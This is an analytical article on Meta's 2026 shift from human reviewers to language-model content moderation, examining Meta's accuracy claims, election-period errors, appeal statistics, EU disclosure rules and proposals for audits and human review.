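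### Meta's transition, from March to November 2026

On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these as tools based on large language models, and names Accenture as one of the outside firms that supply Meta's human moderators. Meta promised to deploy each system only once it consistently performed better than the existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

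In early tests described in the announcement, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Meta's systems also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. Most of the examples concern scams, impersonation and solicitation, so they give little evidence of how the systems would handle posts like the woman's video, where the decision depends on an exception for quoted abuse.

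Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. This figure describes coverage, not accuracy. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, restates it as 98% of the languages spoken online, which is a much larger claim. A fairly small number of widely spoken languages can reach nearly everyone online, and the remaining 2% of people could speak hundreds of smaller ones.

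heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises a Financial Times report from late June, which found that language models had replaced people for half of all review requests. Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Other summaries describe the scope of this target differently. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits it to specific content formats, and Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, limits it to some categories of violation. None of the summaries applies it to all of Meta's moderation.

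Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars, but Meta says its purpose is to improve quality. Some employees thought Meta was moving too fast and had too few measures of how well the models performed, which Meta disputes. One insider, quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, said the models still removed harmless content or made it harder to find.

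In August, Reuters reported that Meta had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and giving much of their work to AI agents, but abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's summary, *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* adds that employees had also protested, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dropped a second wave of layoffs. The plan covered the whole company, so the 60% isn't a figure for moderators, but its failure shows that Meta's leaders had overestimated how soon AI could take over other kinds of work.

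On November 25, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees about content moderation. Harrison Dupré (2026) relays their account in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said that some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams found that they no longer existed. They also said that the AI systems misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now had more trouble getting wrongful removals reversed. These reports are first-hand, but they include no error rates, and each employee may know only one part of a very large operation.

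### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta replied to the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. Meta had given the Financial Times the same figures in June, so it isn't clear whether the tests are newer than that. It had also recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it isn't clear which model was tested.

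Both numbers are relative, and Meta doesn't give the human error rate behind them. Its published precision for Facebook, about 91%, gives a rough idea of the scale. If human reviewers were wrong in nine of every 100 actions, 13% fewer mistakes would leave about 7.8. If they found 60 of every 100 violations, a model that found 10% more would find 66 and still miss 34.

Meta also needs reference labels to count mistakes, and it hasn't said who supplied them. Labels from policy experts would make this a fair test, but labels from ordinary reviewers could favour the models. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models and the labels could share mistakes.

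The choice of posts also affects the measured results. Meta intends to use models where they have already beaten the existing methods, so an average over only those areas would favour the models almost by definition. It also wouldn't predict how they would perform on the content that people still review.

After the handover, comparing human reviewers and models on their daily work would be even less fair. Suppose that both make mistakes on 2% of easy posts and 30% of hard ones. If models take the easy posts and reviewers take the hard ones, the reviewers' error rate will be 15 times the models'. Meta could avoid this by giving both the same randomly chosen posts.

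An average can also conceal a large decline in some languages. In the invented example below, reviewers and models each decide the same 10,000 cases:

| Languages | Cases | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 520 (6.5%) | −35% |
| Less widely used | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 350 (17.5%) | +75% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) | −13% |

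Here the models make 13% fewer mistakes overall, as Meta reports, but 75% more in the less widely used languages, which would fit what the employees told the Guardian. Both accounts could therefore be accurate. Meta could settle the question by publishing its results for each language.

Differences between languages have been extreme in the past. EFF cites documents leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, which say the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Presumably this means 77% of the deletions were wrong, since Facebook clearly didn't delete three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. That software predates today's language models, which may do far better, but an average over all languages would have hidden the problem then and could hide it again.

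The total number of mistakes also depends on how many posts are reviewed. If models reviewed twice as many posts as people used to, with 13% fewer mistakes per post, the total would rise by 74%. A model also tends to misread a rule in the same way each time, whereas a thousand reviewers misread it in many different ways. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* adds that most platforms adapt existing foundation models rather than develop their own, so a bias from the original training can spread to several platforms at once.

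### Errors during two elections

Meta's automated systems made several public mistakes in October 2026, shortly before elections in Brazil and the United States. Wallace reports that the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was restricting sharing of some of his posts. The campaign also showed that Meta's translation software had turned "future prisoner", an insult aimed at his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro, into "future president".

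The court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone, and Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed by candidate, which made the technical explanation less convincing. Such a difference doesn't prove intent, although the effect on the campaign would be the same whether or not the errors were intended. A classifier can make more mistakes about one candidate because that candidate's supporters use words associated with violations, or because opponents report more of the posts.

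On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts.

These cases are weak evidence about language models as moderators, because one involved translation, another involved a security system that monitors account behavior, and Meta hasn't explained exactly what caused the restrictions on Lula's posts. But they do show a limit of Meta's 13% figure. It describes enforcement against violating content, so it probably doesn't count wrongful suspensions by a security system, although the account's owner loses just as much.

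Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's AI was also deleting ordinary users' Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users who appealed often reached only more AI. In March, Meta had said that people would continue to play a key role in some decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. Both statements can be true only if people oversee the process without reading most of the appeals, or if many appeals never reach a person.

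### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reveal more than Meta has about its new systems. Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, and the largest must do so separately for each official EU language. A gap like the one in the invented table should then be visible, at least between official EU languages such as German and Maltese.

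The requirement doesn't cover Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, which aren't official EU languages. The evidence of poor performance is strongest for languages like these. EFF cites a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, that found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili. The report attributes these problems to companies hiring too few annotators who speak the languages. A model tested against such labels could score well and still misjudge ordinary speech.

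A published error rate depends on how the platform looked for errors. Experts who relabel a random sample of automated decisions can find mistakes that no user appealed. If the platform counts only the decisions it later reversed, it misses those mistakes, along with any for which it wrongly rejected an appeal. TikTok's figure of 97.6% for automated decisions "confirmed as correct" is hard to interpret because it depends on who confirmed them and how.

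### What appeals can show

Users appeal only some decisions, so the share of appeals that succeed isn't an error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. The table shows what could happen under three appeal systems. In the first two, people review the appeals and always decide correctly. In the third, a model reviews them and repeats two thirds of the original mistakes.

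| | Easy to appeal, people decide | Hard to appeal, people decide | Easy to appeal, a model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 45 | 9 | 45 |
| Successful appeals | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 13% |
| Share of all removals reversed | 3% | 0.6% | 1% |

The true error rate is 10% in every column, but the figures in the last two rows range from 0.6% to 40%. The 13% in the third column is close to the true rate only by coincidence. Making appeals harder cuts the share of removals reversed from 3% to 0.6%, which a platform could present as an improvement in accuracy. Replacing the human reviewers with a model cuts the success rate of appeals from 40% to 13%, again with no change in the true error rate.

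Successful appeals set a minimum for the error rate. If an appeal body that decides correctly reverses 30 of 1,000 removals, at least 3% were wrong. In the EU, platforms lost 52% of the disputes that outside bodies resolved, and those losses can also be read as mistakes that the platforms' own processes didn't fix.

Changes in appeals over time can be useful if the appeal process stays the same. A sudden rise in successful appeals from Portuguese speakers, for example, would be a good reason to examine the Portuguese decisions. But in 2026 Meta changed its support tools as well as its moderation models. Its new AI assistant can explain why Meta removed a post and what the options for appeal are, so more people may appeal even if accuracy hasn't changed.

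Meta's use of appeal decisions as training data creates another difficulty. Appeals provide many useful disputed cases, but few of the violations that nobody noticed. And if models begin to decide appeals as well, training on their decisions instead of human ones would teach the next model the same mistakes. Meta would have to keep paying people to decide some appeals, if only to get fresh labels.

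### Checks on automated decisions

The most common proposal is to let models decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to people. This depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong, but Wang and Song found that some models make most of their mistakes with high confidence. Reddit's proposed limit on automation is based on how clear a community's rules are instead of the model's confidence.

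People don't always settle an uncertain case either. In the Oversight Board's 2024 case *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech*, Meta's automated systems had flagged a video 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then reached opposite decisions, so policy and subject experts had to decide the case. They found that the video broke no rule, and the Board agreed. The reviewers' disagreement showed that the case needed experts. With only one reviewer or one model, the decision would have depended on which one got the case. Having two people review a case requires enough staff, and the employees quoted by the Guardian say some of Meta's teams no longer have enough.

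Random audits can find mistakes that the model doesn't flag and users don't report. EFF wants companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, with particular attention to smaller languages, vulnerable communities and conflict zones. Aswad and colleagues call for audits of the models' actual performance and for using the results to retrain them.

The larger the difference, the fewer decisions auditors need to relabel to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the overall difference in the invented table (10% against 8.7%), they would need nearly 8,000 randomly chosen decisions by reviewers and as many by models. For the increase from 10% to 17.5% in the less widely used languages, about 330 of each would be enough. A platform could therefore check 80 languages for serious failures by relabelling roughly 53,000 decisions, a modest number for a company of Meta's size. The auditors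 would also have to sample posts that the models left up, or they would find only wrongful removals and no missed violations.

Appeals heard by people are a check on individual decisions. The Digital Services Act prohibits large platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, and EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly. Outside bodies decided 52% of disputes against platforms, which is the best available evidence that independent review corrects mistakes, though only for users who persist that far.

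Human review after a suspension can come too late. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. No Kings' account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of its event, which a two-hour deadline would have allowed. For accounts like these, a platform could require a person to approve a suspension beforehand unless there is immediate danger. It would need a fair way to choose the accounts, because limiting the protection to presidential candidates would leave out local organisers.

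Outsiders could check claims such as Meta's if they had access to test data. Aswad and colleagues urge Meta to publish its test results, including those from tests in which people deliberately try to make the models fail, and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. According to Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, concluded in October that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

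Independent researchers have found errors that the platforms had not reported. Bluesky's system, for example, missed most of the violations in a random sample. Researchers could check this because Bluesky's posts are public. Meta would have reasons to keep some of its test posts private, since they contain users' data and could help people evade detection. It could still give approved researchers supervised access to those posts and publish error rates by language and type of violation, neither of which would help anyone evade the rules.

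### Should models replace reviewers?

The strongest argument for automation is that it could spare human moderators from viewing graphic content. EFF is critical of automated moderation but acknowledges that moderators have to look at horrifying material, often for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants to give to AI.

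Automation doesn't remove this burden completely, because people also label the material that trains and tests the models. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) recalls a 2023 Time investigation that found Kenyan contractors had earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content to train an earlier ChatGPT model. But training can need far fewer labels than daily moderation does. In Meta's training study, reinforcement learning worked with a few hundred examples per task. A platform would need more for testing, but total exposure could still fall a great deal. Automation also eliminates jobs. RMIT reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their work when Meta ended a contract in February 2026.

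Models are also faster and easier to expand. Meta says it can increase capacity in any language as needed, whereas finding and training hundreds of reviewers who speak a particular language takes much longer than most crises last. In a submission to the Oversight Board, CyberWell (2026) says language models could also give users better explanations and leave human teams more time for complicated cases.

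Consistency is a more limited benefit. Two users who post the same quoted slur should get the same decision, and they are more likely to get it from a single model with fixed settings than from two reviewers on different shifts. But if the model misapplies the exception for quoted slurs, it will remove both posts.

The main argument against replacing human reviewers is that some decisions need knowledge that a model may lack. CyberWell gives the example of an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because the words sound alike. A reviewer who doesn't know this code could easily miss the video's meaning, so the example supports keeping specialists more than keeping large numbers of general reviewers.

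The Oversight Board began research in October 2026 on how the industry should use language models in moderation while respecting free expression and human rights, and it invited public comments. In March, its co-chairs had said that Meta's plan could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but warned that models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want independent oversight whether people or models make the decisions, and have offered to provide it. The Board's earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, recommended continually testing how automated systems perform for the users most at risk.

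EFF goes further. The first of its eight recommendations is that automated systems should help human moderators, not replace them, which is incompatible with a target of 90% automation. It also wants companies to disclose when they use automation, assess the effects on human rights and audit their outside suppliers. In two of the recommendations, it asks governments not to require automated moderation or dictate how platforms design their systems.

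EFF and Meta also use different standards for when a model is good enough. Meta will deploy a system once it consistently performs better than the current method. EFF supports the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies may automate removals only when they have sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. The two standards may lead to the same decision where the current method works well. But suppose 77% of a platform's terrorism-related deletions in Arabic are wrong, and a new model reduces that to 50%. Meta's standard would allow the new model, which would be better for users than the old one. Under the Santa Clara standard, the platform shouldn't let either system delete posts automatically.
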